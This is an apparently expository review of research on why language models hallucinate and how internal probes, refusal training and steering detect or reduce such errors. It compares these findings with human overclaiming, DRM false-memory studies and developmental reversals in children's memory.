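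The available error rates for the strongest models of 2026 come from unusually difficult questions, so they aren't estimates of how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra got 18.2% of Wu and Xiao's invented-vocabulary questions wrong without an explanation and 1.8% with one. GPT-5.6 Terra got an estimated 13.2% of the contract questions wrong without the definitions.

The questions were also multiple choice, so they don't show how often either model would decline to answer. The five models that Sadi and colleagues tested in May 2026 asked for clarification or declined on 32% to 36% of incomplete questions, but these were open-weight models, and the figures may not apply to GPT-6 Astra. The low AUROCs for redefined words come from DeepSeek V4 Flash, so they don't establish that GPT-6 Astra's confidence would be equally uninformative.

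## Measurements inside models during recall and error

Confidence scores miss many of the wrong answers that come from association, but the activity inside a model might still contain a sign of the error. Researchers can record every number that an open model computes while it answers a question, change any of those numbers, and run the model again.

### From a name to an answer

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer updates every token's hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, while other parts of the layer work on each token separately. The model predicts the next word from the last token's hidden state in the final layer.

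Mor Geva and colleagues described in 2023 how models use these layers to complete a sentence such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Their paper, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, divides the process into three steps:

1. In the early layers, the hidden states for "Barack Obama" gain information about him that the sentence doesn't contain.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token, "of".
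3. In the upper layers, the model extracts the attribute that the sentence calls for, here "Honolulu".

This account explains correct answers, but the same steps could also produce a wrong one. If the information that builds up at Obama's name includes "Chicago", attention may carry it to the last token along with the correct city. The error would then occur only in the third step, when the model selects Chicago.

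### Errors that depend on the name

Cheang and colleagues tested whether wrong answers take this route. They used facts from Wikidata, a public database, to make 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". They left out birthplaces because a city and a country can both be correct, so their Obama example is only an illustration. Two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, completed each prompt using greedy decoding.

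The researchers then blocked attention from the person's name and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p_i and q_i are the probabilities of token i before and after blocking, and m_i is the average of the two, then

JS = ½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i / m_i)

The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if the model's probabilities before and after blocking have no overlap. For example, if blocking changes the probabilities of three possible names from 80%, 10% and 10% to 10%, 10% and 80%, the divergence is 0.45. If it changes them from 40%, 30% and 30% to 30%, 35% and 35%, the divergence is 0.008.

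The average divergence for correct answers served as the cut-off. Wrong answers above it counted as associated hallucinations, because they depended strongly on what the model had learned about the person, and those below it counted as unassociated hallucinations.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

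Associated hallucinations made up 16% of LLaMA's 8,787 errors, but their share depended on how well known the person was. Cheang and colleagues divided people into three levels of popularity by the monthly views of their Wikipedia pages. For the least popular people, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated hallucinations. For the most popular, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated hallucinations were therefore about 1% of the errors about the least popular people and 29% of those about the most popular, whom users probably ask about more often.

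### What happens inside the model

Associated hallucinations looked much like correct answers at each of the three steps. In the early layers, the hidden states for the person's name had about the same average size, or norm, for associated hallucinations as for correct answers. The norm was up to 5% smaller for unassociated hallucinations, which suggests the model had learned less about those people. In the middle layers, attention carried about as much information from the name to the last token for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, and less for unassociated ones.

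In early layers, the last token's hidden states were similar across all prompts, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. By layer 25 of LLaMA's 32, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, because each name had added different information. Among unassociated hallucinations it fell only to about 0.5, because the hidden states still mostly reflected the prompts' shared wording.

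As a result, unassociated hallucinations formed a separate cluster, while associated hallucinations were mixed in with correct answers. The silhouette coefficient is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. It was 0.40 between unassociated hallucinations and correct answers, and 0.002 between associated hallucinations and correct answers.

Cheang and colleagues then tested whether any signal could separate correct answers from wrong ones. Some of their detectors were probes, small classifiers that they trained on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested on other answers. The table gives AUROCs for LLaMA.

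| Signal | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Answer probability was useless for detecting associated hallucinations but fairly good for detecting unassociated ones. Similarly, students in Roediger and McDermott's first experiment were often sure they had heard the critical lures but rarely sure they had heard weakly related words.

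Here too, an overall score can hide the detector's failure on associated errors. If these make up 16% of all errors, the AUROC for answer probability over all errors is 0.16 × 0.49 + 0.84 × 0.86 = 0.80, and a developer might conclude that the detector works.

### Training a model to refuse

Developers sometimes train a model to decline questions it tends to get wrong. Cheang and colleagues trained one version of LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, and another to refuse 1,000 that had produced associated ones. They also trained both versions on 1,000 correct answers that the models were supposed to keep giving.

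On new questions, the version trained on unassociated hallucinations refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations, 28% of those that had led to associated hallucinations, and 29.5% of those that the original model had answered correctly. It had apparently learned to refuse when it had little information about a person, rather than when its answer would be wrong.

The version trained on associated hallucinations refused only 33% of new questions that had produced associated hallucinations, and 23.5% of those that had produced unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues think the hidden states in associated hallucinations vary too much from person to person for the model to learn a common pattern.

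Refusal training can therefore make the remaining errors harder to detect. If the first version's refusal rates held across all 12,293 prompts, the share of its answers that were correct would rise from 29% to 51%. But associated hallucinations would also rise from 16% to 43% of its errors, because the training would remove mostly the other kind.

### How much the labels explain

Some of the similarity between associated hallucinations and correct answers comes from the way Cheang and colleagues defined the groups. They selected associated hallucinations for their strong dependence on attention to the name, so this attention is expected to be strong. The researchers acknowledge this and point out that disrupting the hidden states of the name or of the last token also had similar effects on both groups. But these tests aren't fully independent of the labels, because if blocking information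 from the name changes an answer, corrupting that information at its source should usually change it too.

The definition may also explain part of the difference in answer probability. When a model spreads its probability thinly over many names, blocking attention often changes little, as in the second numerical example above. The cut-off would then tend to put low-probability errors in the unassociated group and high-probability errors in the associated one before anyone tested a detector.

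Popularity provides better evidence, because Cheang and colleagues measured it outside the model. Associated hallucinations about obscure people were rare, which also helps address the possibility that the model was only guessing from names. A model that had learned nothing about a family could still use a child's surname to guess the father's, but this should work about as well for obscure people.

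The best probe's AUROC for associated hallucinations was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), clearly above chance. For Mistral, it was 0.63. These hidden states therefore differ in some way between right and wrong answers, although the difference may not reflect truth. Every associated hallucination had a divergence above the average for correct answers, so many correct answers must have depended less strongly on the name. A probe could detect that difference in strength. Matching right and wrong answers on divergence would rule this out.

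With a probe score cutoff of 0.5, the detector for LLaMA caught 60% of associated hallucinations and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. It would help somewhat in choosing which answers to check, but it would miss 40% of these hallucinations.

Both models are small and date from 2024, and the prompts covered four kinds of fact about people. Neither model had been trained as an assistant before the refusal experiment. Cheang and colleagues didn't ask the models to state their confidence. The results therefore don't establish how well probes would work on the strongest models of 2026.

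### Errors in choosing between two people

A later paper, *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026), used different labels but also found that probes had trouble with errors related to association. Models had to choose between two people who shared some attributes. One question described a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the act All-Stars, and offered Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart as answers. The model chose Clapton, even though the second clue rules him out. Tong and colleagues suggest that it associated the record label more strongly with Clapton than with Stewart.

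To test such explanations, the researchers replaced the internal vectors for a clue with an average vector, which removed most of the clue's meaning, and measured how much the model's preference between the two people changed. On questions about scientists, the average change was 0.45 log probability per token when the original answer was wrong and 0.50 when it was right. Right answers therefore depended on individual clues at least as much as wrong ones did. However, pairs of clues favoured opposite people more often when the answer was wrong (19.3% of pairs) than when it was right (13.7%).

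Tong and colleagues also manipulated the strength of associations by giving three models extra training on 50 pairs of fictional people, varying how often a fact appeared with each person. After training, the models' preferences shifted towards the person who had appeared with the fact more often. At the greatest imbalance, the average shift was 0.56 in Ministral-3 but only 0.06 in Llama-3.2. These results support the idea that association influences which person a model chooses, at least for facts learned in this kind of training.

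The questions about scientists come from *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), which also tested models with separate questions about the facts needed to choose correctly. Claude, in a setting labelled "low", answered both fact questions correctly for 76% of items. It still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases, and these mistakes made up 61% of all its errors.

Tong and colleagues tested detectors on questions for which Llama-3.1-8B had shown it could supply the relevant facts. Three detectors based on hidden states had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.73, and three based on uncertainty had 0.52 to 0.59. On the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA, the hidden-state detectors reached 0.73 to 0.87 and the uncertainty detectors reached 0.71 to 0.75.

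A method that removed influential clues one after another did much better, with an AUROC of 0.91. If the model had chosen Clapton because of the record label, removing the label might let the other clue lead it to Stewart. Removing the decisive clue behind a correct choice would more often leave the model undecided. However, the method needs an alternative answer to compare with the model's, and in the study that alternative was the correct answer whenever the model was wrong. In ordinary use, someone would have to supply a good alternative before knowing whether the first answer was wrong.

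These results support Cheang and colleagues but don't replicate their experiment, because Tong and colleagues grouped questions by whether the model could supply the facts rather than by how strongly its wrong answer depended on a name.

### Familiar names and the default refusal

Research on whether models recognise names helps explain why errors about popular people are hard to detect. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a few active features chosen from thousands. Some features were active for people, films, cities and songs the models could answer questions about, and others for ones they couldn't.

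Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names made the chat models refuse more questions, while strengthening those for familiar names made them answer more, even about things they had no information on. According to *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), the features also influence the attention heads that extract a person's attributes, so they act on the second step of Geva's account.

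Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Features that lead the model to say it can't answer a question are active by default. If the question contains a familiar name, other features suppress them and the model answers. For example, the model says that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but it declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model said that Batkin played chess.

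The mechanism can also fail without any interference. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. The error seems to occur in this order:

1. Karpathy's name is familiar, so the features for a known answer become active.
2. These features suppress the default refusal, even though the model may not have learned which papers Karpathy wrote.
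3. The model still has to name a paper, and it names a well-known one from Karpathy's field.

The choice of title fits an associative error, since Karpathy worked on image recognition and co-wrote a different paper about the ImageNet competition. The researchers traced these steps in a simplified copy of the model, though, and said their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One example also can't show how often errors arise this way.

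The default refusal is the closest thing researchers have described inside a model to the monitoring half of the activation-monitoring account. A person who hesitates over "sleep" tries to work out whether they heard that word. But in the Karpathy example, the refusal depended on whether the model recognised the person in the question, and nothing comparable seems to have checked the title in the answer.

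This fits the results for refusal training, where the model seemed to learn to refuse questions about unfamiliar people. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) also interprets the signal it measured as familiarity rather than truth. In the Bielik models, which are trained mainly for Polish, recognition of a name appears long before reliable knowledge about it. A model may therefore go through a stage where it recognises a person well enough to answer questions about them but has not learned enough to answer correctly.

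### The case for a signal of correctness

Other studies have found internal signals that predict whether an answer is correct. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), Hadas Orgad and colleagues found that these signals were strongest at the tokens of the answer itself, such as the name or number, but their probes often failed on kinds of question they hadn't been trained on. Cheang and colleagues based their last-token probe on this work.

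In *Inside-Out* (2025), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues used probes to rank right and wrong answers to the same question. The probes generally ranked them better than the model's own probabilities did. Sometimes the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Because each ranking covered only one question, familiarity with the person in the question could not explain it. Cheang and colleagues' detectors compared answers about different people, so differences between those people could have hidden a weaker signal of correctness.

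*HACK*, by Simhi and colleagues, gives further evidence against a completely negative conclusion. The researchers trained probes on errors that models made on questions the models had earlier answered correctly. A probe trained with one style of prompt did almost as well with others, within about five percentage points. Unlike methods based on uncertainty, the probes also detected confident errors nearly as often as other errors.

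Perhaps when a model has learned the correct answer, that answer leaves a trace in the hidden state. If a model has learned "polar bear" but answers "Arctic fox", a probe might detect the conflict. If it has never learned who someone's father was, there is no correct name to conflict with the wrong one. Cheang and colleagues' associated hallucinations probably include many cases like this. But the explanation fits Tong and colleagues' results less well, because their probes did poorly even when the model could supply the relevant facts.

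A probe can also look more accurate on true and false statements compiled mostly by people than on text written by language models. In *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, Srey, Wu and Luu (2025) trained a classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states as the model checked whether statements were true, using the model's stated confidence in place of human labels. The classifier was right about 90% of the time on mostly human-compiled statements, but only 68% of the time on Wikipedia-style text that other language models had written. Even with human labels, accuracy on that text was 78%.

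False statements that people compile for a test may be easy to reject because they don't fit what the model has learned. Statements that a language model generates are already filtered to some extent, because the model assigned them a high enough probability to produce them. Srey and colleagues didn't separate associated errors from others, so the lower score doesn't measure associated errors specifically.

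### Truth and the model's own judgement

Even a probe that predicts correctness well may be detecting whether the model would call its answer correct. The model's judgement and the answer's actual correctness usually agree, so an ordinary test can't show which one the probe detects. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for cases where they disagree.

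Lu sampled eight answers to each question from a model, kept one right and one wrong answer where possible, and asked the same model whether each was correct. Lu counted only fairly definite judgements, where the probability of "yes" was at least 70% or at most 30%, and mainly compared right answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed. In this comparison, a probe should score the right answers higher if it detects truth, and the wrong answers higher if it detects the model's judgement.

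An invented example shows how both kinds of information can be present and the probe still follow the model's judgement. Suppose correctness changes one number in the hidden state by 1 in either direction, and the model's judgement changes another by 2. A simple probe takes the average state for endorsed right answers minus the average state for rejected wrong answers, which gives (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). It scores an answer by multiplying each number by the corresponding weight and adding the results:

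| Answer | Hidden state | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Right, endorsed | (1, 2) | 10 |
| Wrong, endorsed | (−1, 2) | 6 |
| Right, rejected | (1, −2) | −6 |
| Wrong, rejected | (−1, −2) | −10 |

The probe separates the first and last rows perfectly, but it ranks the endorsed wrong answer well above the rejected right one.

Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. Lu built probes from only the difference between right and wrong answers, using either mathematics problems or questions about film actors, and tested each probe on the other subject. In all eight tests, the probe tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87. Lu also used the models' judgements to calculate separate directions for correctness and endorsement. The endorsement direction carried over to the other subject in every test, but the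 correctness direction did not.

These cases came from questions on which a model gave both right and wrong answers and then judged them firmly, so they don't show how often probes fail in ordinary use. The probes were also simple differences between averages, and a more complex probe might recover the information about truth. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a probe detects truth just because it is accurate on ordinary questions. If a model would endorse an associated hallucination when asked about it, a probe of this kind would probably classify it as true too, though Lu didn't test that directly.

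### Comparison with brain recordings

Recordings from brains and models reveal how recall happens more readily than whether its result is true. Much of the brain's activity is similar for true and false recognition. Likewise, in language models, information flows from a name to an answer in a similar way whether the answer is correct or a hallucination based on associations with that name.

Recordings from brains and from models both sometimes contain information that doesn't reach the answer. Activity in early visual areas differed between studied shapes and similar new ones that people often confused with them, and Gekhman and colleagues' probes gave high ranks to some correct answers that the model never produced. The evidence from models is stronger in two respects. Researchers can test single answers instead of averages over many trials, and they can block a particular connection to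 see whether the answer changes, whereas most of the brain studies could only record activity.

A recording of brain activity could in principle distinguish a studied word from a lure, because studied words can leave sensory traces that a lure lacks. A language model, however, learns only from text, and text that mentions both Obama and Chicago strengthens the association whether or not the text is accurate. Much of that text is true, since Obama lived and worked in Chicago, so the origin of the association doesn't show that "born in Chicago" is wrong.

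## Claims to know things that do not exist

A model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace is wrong about a real person, but people and models also make claims about things that don't exist, such as an invented chemical or treaty. Psychologists call this overclaiming when people do it. The term goes back to a 1972 consumer survey by Phillips and Clancy, who asked people how familiar they were with a list of nonexistent items.

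### The overclaiming questionnaire

A list of only invented items can measure how readily people claim knowledge, but not how much they have. In *The Over-Claiming Technique* (2003), Paulhus, Harms and colleagues therefore mixed invented items with real ones. Their questionnaire has 150 names and terms from ten fields, including history, the physical sciences and consumer products. Each field has 12 real items and three invented ones that sound as if they belong. The physical sciences list includes the real terms "plate tectonics" and "Manhattan Project" and the invented terms "cholarine" and "ultra-lipid". People rate their familiarity with each item from 0 (never heard of it) to 6 (know it very well).

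The scoring treats a claim to know a real item as a hit and a claim to know an invented one as a false alarm. Suppose Ann gives a rating above 0 to 72 of the 120 real items (60%) and 9 of the 30 invented ones (30%). The z values are 0.253 and −0.524, so

d′ = 0.253 − (−0.524) = 0.78

c = −(0.253 − 0.524) / 2 = 0.14

Here d′ measures knowledge and c measures bias. The table compares Ann with two other invented respondents:

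| | Real items claimed | Invented items claimed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Ben | 80% | 53% | 0.76 | −0.46 |
| Cara | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |

Ben knows about as much as Ann but claims more of everything, so his c is lower. Paulhus and colleagues reverse the sign of c so that a higher score means more overclaiming. They also repeat the calculation with stricter definitions of a claim, such as a rating above 1 or above 2, and average the results.

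Used alone, this measure would make a knowledgeable person look like an overclaimer. Cara claims no more invented items than Ann, but her c is lower because she knows more real ones. Paulhus and colleagues therefore statistically control for d′ whenever they use the bias score to predict something else.

In their first main study, 137 students claimed at least slight familiarity with 44% of the real items and 25% of the invented ones. Students with higher accuracy scores did better on an intelligence test. Those with higher bias scores scored higher for narcissism on a personality questionnaire, and members of their discussion groups rated them as more boastful.

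A student could claim to know "cholarine" because they want to look knowledgeable, because they feel they know chemistry, or because the word resembles "chlorine". The bias score can't distinguish these causes, but some experiments have varied one at a time.

### Wanting to look knowledgeable

To test the effect of self-presentation, Paulhus and colleagues had 76 students fill in one short version of the questionnaire honestly and another while trying to make the best possible impression. Although the researchers had warned them that some items didn't exist, the students claimed to know more when trying to impress, so people can overclaim on purpose.

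People also overclaim without being asked to impress anyone. Under ordinary instructions, bias scores were unrelated to a scale that measures deliberate efforts to look good to others, but they correlated with a scale of exaggerated beliefs about oneself that people seem to hold sincerely. Paulhus and colleagues concluded that habitual overclaimers mostly believe their claims.

Another experiment compared students who were told that some items didn't exist with students who were told only that some were very difficult. The warned students claimed less, so people have some control over their answers. But the analysis left out warned students who hadn't noticed the warning. If careless readers also overclaim more, leaving them out of only one group would exaggerate the effect.

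### Feeling that one knows the field

In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning tested whether people judge if they know a term by how expert they think they are in general. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 people rated their knowledge of personal finance and of 15 financial terms. Three of the terms were invented: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew.

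The pattern was specific to each field. People who rated themselves highly in biology, for example, tended to overclaim in biology. A general wish to impress doesn't easily explain this. Even when warned that some terms would be fictitious, self-described experts were more likely to claim familiarity with "meta-toxins" and "bio-sexual".

These correlations have another possible explanation. People who have read a lot of biology may rate themselves highly and also know more real terms that "meta-toxins" could remind them of. To rule this out, the researchers changed how knowledgeable people felt. They randomly assigned people to an easy quiz about famous American cities, a hard quiz about obscure places, or no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz rated their knowledge of American geography more highly and then claimed more knowledge of places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. A short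 quiz on famous cities could hardly have taught them anything that resembled Cashmere, so feeling like experts probably caused the extra claims.

That feeling might make an invented place seem more familiar, or it might lower how familiar a place must seem before people say they know it. In the second case, people should also claim to know real places more often. But all three groups recognised the real places, and places such as Philadelphia are so well known that there is little room for an increase. Obscure real towns would be a better test.

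Some people may overclaim because they find most things familiar. Williams, Paulhus and Nathanson (2002), in *The Nature of Overclaiming*, gave 211 students real and invented items to rate, then tested which items they remembered seeing. Students who tended to call items "old" whether or not the items had appeared also tended to overclaim (a correlation of 0.30). Narcissism had a separate effect of similar size. The study provides the most direct link between overclaiming and recognition memory, but part of the correlation may come from the way responses were collected. Students answered both tests on five-point scales, so anyone who favoured high ratings would have scored highly on both.

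Williams and colleagues also varied how long each item stayed on the screen. Students who saw items for one second were less accurate than those who saw them for four, but no more biased. The researchers concluded that overclaiming is automatic. But people claim less when a warning gives them a reason to be careful, which suggests that this conclusion is too strong.

Jerrim, Parker and Shure applied the method to a much larger group in 2019, using data from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. The survey had asked students how well they knew mathematics terms, including the invented "proper numbers", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fractions". In the English-speaking countries they compared, boys claimed more knowledge of the invented terms than girls, and students from richer families claimed more than students from poorer ones. Students who overclaimed also tended to have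 a high opinion of their abilities. Self-presentation or sincere overconfidence could explain these differences, and the survey can't distinguish between them because it didn't vary either one.

### Resembling a real term

Paulhus and colleagues raised the possibility that only people who have heard of "chlorine" claim to know "cholarine". "Cholarine" would then resemble a critical lure, because the error would come from something the person really learned. The closest match is a list of similar-sounding words, such as "sleet" and "keep", that leads people to falsely remember "sleep".

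Other invented items resemble memory-conjunction errors like "snowman". "Fixed-rate deduction" joins part of "fixed-rate mortgage" to part of "tax deduction", and "proper numbers" is one word away from "proper fractions". "Cashmere, Oregon" resembles Cashmere, Washington, a real town in the neighboring state.

Wanting to impress and feeling like an expert should both make people more likely to claim to know any invented term in a field, but resemblance should do so only when the term is similar to a real one they know. An experiment could test this by comparing "cholarine" with an equally scientific-sounding word that doesn't resemble a real term. The existing questionnaire is poorly suited to this because Paulhus and colleagues kept invented items that helped distinguish narcissists from other people, rather than choosing items by their measured similarity to real terms.

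Even a claim to know "cholarine" differs from a false memory of hearing "sleep" on a list. The person claims to have come across the word at some time in their life, which is much harder to check than whether a speaker said it five minutes ago. Some people may also take "cholarine" for a misprint of "chlorine", in which case they are reporting real knowledge and their only mistake is overlooking the spelling.

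### Asking models about invented things

The questionnaire seemed too easy for one language model. In *Assessing the nature of large language models*, Speed (2023) gave it to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, hoping to measure hallucination. GPT-3.5 got a perfect score twice, so Speed dropped the questionnaire from later sessions. The model was known for giving false answers, so a perfect score did not mean that it would avoid them elsewhere.

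The form of the question may explain this. A familiarity rating leaves open whether "cholarine" exists, and "never heard of it" is one of the possible answers. "What is cholarine used for?" assumes that it exists and asks for a detail, so a model trained to predict how text continues may be more likely to supply one.

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, used questions of this second form. In August 2026 they asked 14 models 750 questions about invented people, organisations, places, scientific concepts and works. The models had no search tools and had to answer without a separate reasoning stage. Any definite answer to these questions is wrong, so the score for this part of the test simplifies to

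score = 0.75R + 0.25(1 − C)

R is the share of questions on which the model declined to answer or hedged, and C is its average stated confidence in the answers it gave.

Scores ranged from 0.106 to 0.932. Because C must lie between 0 and 1, each score limits the possible values of R. The lowest-scoring model declined or hedged on at most 14% of the questions, since 0.75 × 0.14 is already about 0.106, so it gave a definite false answer to at least 86%. The highest-scoring model, Claude 4 Sonnet, declined or hedged on at least 91% of the questions.

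These limits depend on a program that sorted the answers. Two people who sorted a sample of 560 answers from the whole test found about 14 percentage points more refusals and hedges than the program had. The program had also exaggerated the differences between models, so the true range is probably narrower. Still, when the researchers used the human labels to rank the models on the whole test, no model moved by more than three places.

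The test also included questions about obscure but true facts. Models' scores on these had a correlation of 0.91 with their scores on invented things, which suggests that both kinds of question measure how readily a model answers when it has learned little, whether or not there is anything to learn. However, four of the 14 models were versions of Claude and had the four highest overall scores, so part of the correlation may reflect one company's training methods. A model that declined every question would also have scored well on invented things, and the researchers didn't ask matching questions about well-known real things.

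Models' scores on invented things had almost no correlation (−0.14) with their scores on another task, in which they read a document with the answer removed. Nova Pro, an Amazon model, ranked tenth on invented things and first on the documents. With so few models, a moderate relationship could have gone undetected, but testing whether a model notices that a document lacks the answer is a poor substitute for testing it on invented names.

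### Obvious and plausible inventions

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, on questions about things that don't exist. Some questions used obviously invented names, such as "What is the capital of Karvistan?" Others asked about plausible events, dates or institutions, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?" The model declined to answer 40% of the obvious questions but only 13% of the plausible ones.

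With 30 questions of each kind, the difference is 12 refusals against 4, so its size is uncertain. The questions also asked for different things, and the model might decline questions about capitals more often than questions about treaties for reasons unrelated to the name. Asking the same question about both kinds of name would separate the effect of the name from the effect of the question.

Galeone and colleagues also looked for a sign inside the model that a name was invented. They trained probes on 50 questions about invented things and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 of 26 onwards, the probes separated the two groups perfectly (an AUROC of 1), yet the model usually made up an answer about the invented things.

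This perfect score applies only to obvious inventions, because all 50 invented names sounded made up. The size of the vector that represents a name at the input, before the model has processed the question, was enough to classify 83% of the names correctly. The researchers reply that one part of the model also separated well-known real things from obscure ones almost perfectly, which suggests that the signal reflects how much the model has learned about them. That is reasonable, but rare names also tend to be made of unusual pieces of text. Neither result shows that the probes would recognise the Treaty of Valmora as invented.

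The researchers then tried to use the internal signal to make the model refuse. They used steering, which means adding a vector to the model's hidden states while it answers. A vector in the direction that separated the average states for invented and real things made the model refuse *less* often. A different direction that also detected invented things, built from words that typically open cautious or confident answers, reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%.

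One reason may be that the direction for detecting an invention is not the direction for refusing. The cosine between the second detecting direction and a refusal direction was 0.12, an angle of about 83°. Galeone and colleagues therefore mixed the two:

d_mixed = cos(15°) × d_detect + sin(15°) × d_refuse

Here d_refuse is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to d_detect. The mixture is still mostly the detecting direction, with weights of about 0.97 and 0.26. They tested it on new questions:

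| Questions about | Number | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious inventions | 30 | 40% refused | 73% refused |
| Plausible inventions | 30 | 13% refused | 60% refused |
| Well-known real things | 25 | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Obscure real things | 20 | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| Real things that sound invented | 10 | 60% correct | 60% correct |

Steering helped considerably, though it made the model wrongly refuse one question about a real thing. The steered model still made up answers about roughly a quarter of the obvious inventions and 40% of the plausible ones. How much the mixing contributed is unclear, because this test did not compare the mixture with the unmixed detecting direction. In an earlier trial with 20 invented names, the model refused 85% of the questions with the unmixed direction and 90% with the mixture, a difference of one question.

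The angle between the directions doesn't determine how a model behaves. Llama 3.2-1B had a similar angle, yet it refused all the invented names in a small test. Galeone and colleagues infer that its refusals depend on some mechanism they didn't measure. The same kind of steering had little effect on the larger Gemma 2-9B, so the method may not work on bigger models.

### Invented items and wrong neighbours

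An invented name mostly tests a different failure from the one behind "Chicago". A model has learned nothing about Karvistan, so its answer about the capital has to come from the form of the question and the sound of the name. This is close to what Cheang and colleagues call an unassociated hallucination. A signal that the name is unfamiliar can help catch this failure if it affects the answer, but it would be little use for a name as familiar as Obama's. A model could therefore refuse every question about Karvistan and still give the wrong birthplace for a famous person.

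People, too, can score high on overclaiming because they want to impress or feel like experts, and neither reason requires the invented term to resemble anything. Overclaiming still differs from associative false memory when the invented term is plausible, because a name can sound like a treaty without being close to any particular treaty.

Researchers could use invented items to test for the same kind of failure if each item resembled one identifiable real item and they recorded what people or models claimed about the invented one. They could ask someone who claims to know "cholarine" what it is for. If the person mentions swimming pools, the answer probably comes from their knowledge of chlorine. Researchers could also ask a model which county Cashmere, Oregon is in. The real Cashmere is in Chelan County, Washington, so "Chelan County" would suggest that the model drew on the real town,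 while an Oregon county would suggest a guess based on the question.

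## Children, adults and larger models

Memory generally improves as children grow up, and courts have long assumed that children's testimony contains more false memories than adults'. Brainerd and Reyna (2012), in *Reliability of Children’s Testimony in the Era of Developmental Reversals*, note that many controlled experiments since the 1980s have supported this assumption. DRM lists produce the opposite pattern, called a developmental reversal, in which adults falsely remember the critical lure more often than children do. If adults make more of these errors because they know more, larger language models, which have learned more than smaller ones, might also make more of them.

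### More correct words and more lures

Howe, Wimmer and colleagues (2009), in *An Associative-Activation Theory of Children’s and Adults’ Memory Illusions*, tested 250 children and 60 university students. An experimenter read out 12 lists of 14 words, at three seconds per word. Half of the lists were ordinary DRM lists, and the others came from categories such as fruit, with the most typical member left out. After each list, participants circled letters for 30 seconds and then said aloud every word they could remember.

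| Age | Studied words recalled | Lures recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 14% |
| 7 | 30% | 25% |
| 11 | 43% | 34% |
| 18 | 67% | 41% |

A second experiment, with 210 new participants and different lists, gave similar results. Recall of lures rose from 17% at age 5 to 40% at age 18.

The adults' memories were still no less accurate overall. A typical five-year-old recalled about 2.5 of the 14 studied words per list and 0.14 lures, while a typical adult recalled about 9.4 studied words and 0.41 lures. Because the adults also recalled far more studied words, lures made up about 4% of what they recalled, compared with about 5% for the five-year-olds, leaving aside other wrong words.

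Whether older children are more accurate overall than younger ones can depend on the test. Suppose a recognition test is half studied words and half lures. If older children accept 10 percentage points more of the studied words than younger children do, but 20 points more of the lures, their overall accuracy is 5 points lower. *Developmental reversals in false memory* (2008), a review by Brainerd, Reyna and Stephen Ceci, reports that increases in false memory with age sometimes come with a net loss of accuracy.

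Young children also make different errors from older children. In *False Memories in Children*, five-year-olds tended to add words that rhymed with the studied words. The 11-year-olds tended to add words that fitted the list's theme, so their errors were more plausible. Eight-year-olds showed no preference for either type.

### Gist or association

Fuzzy-trace theory attributes the reversal to children's weaker grasp of gist, and Howe's associative-activation theory to their weaker and less automatic associations.

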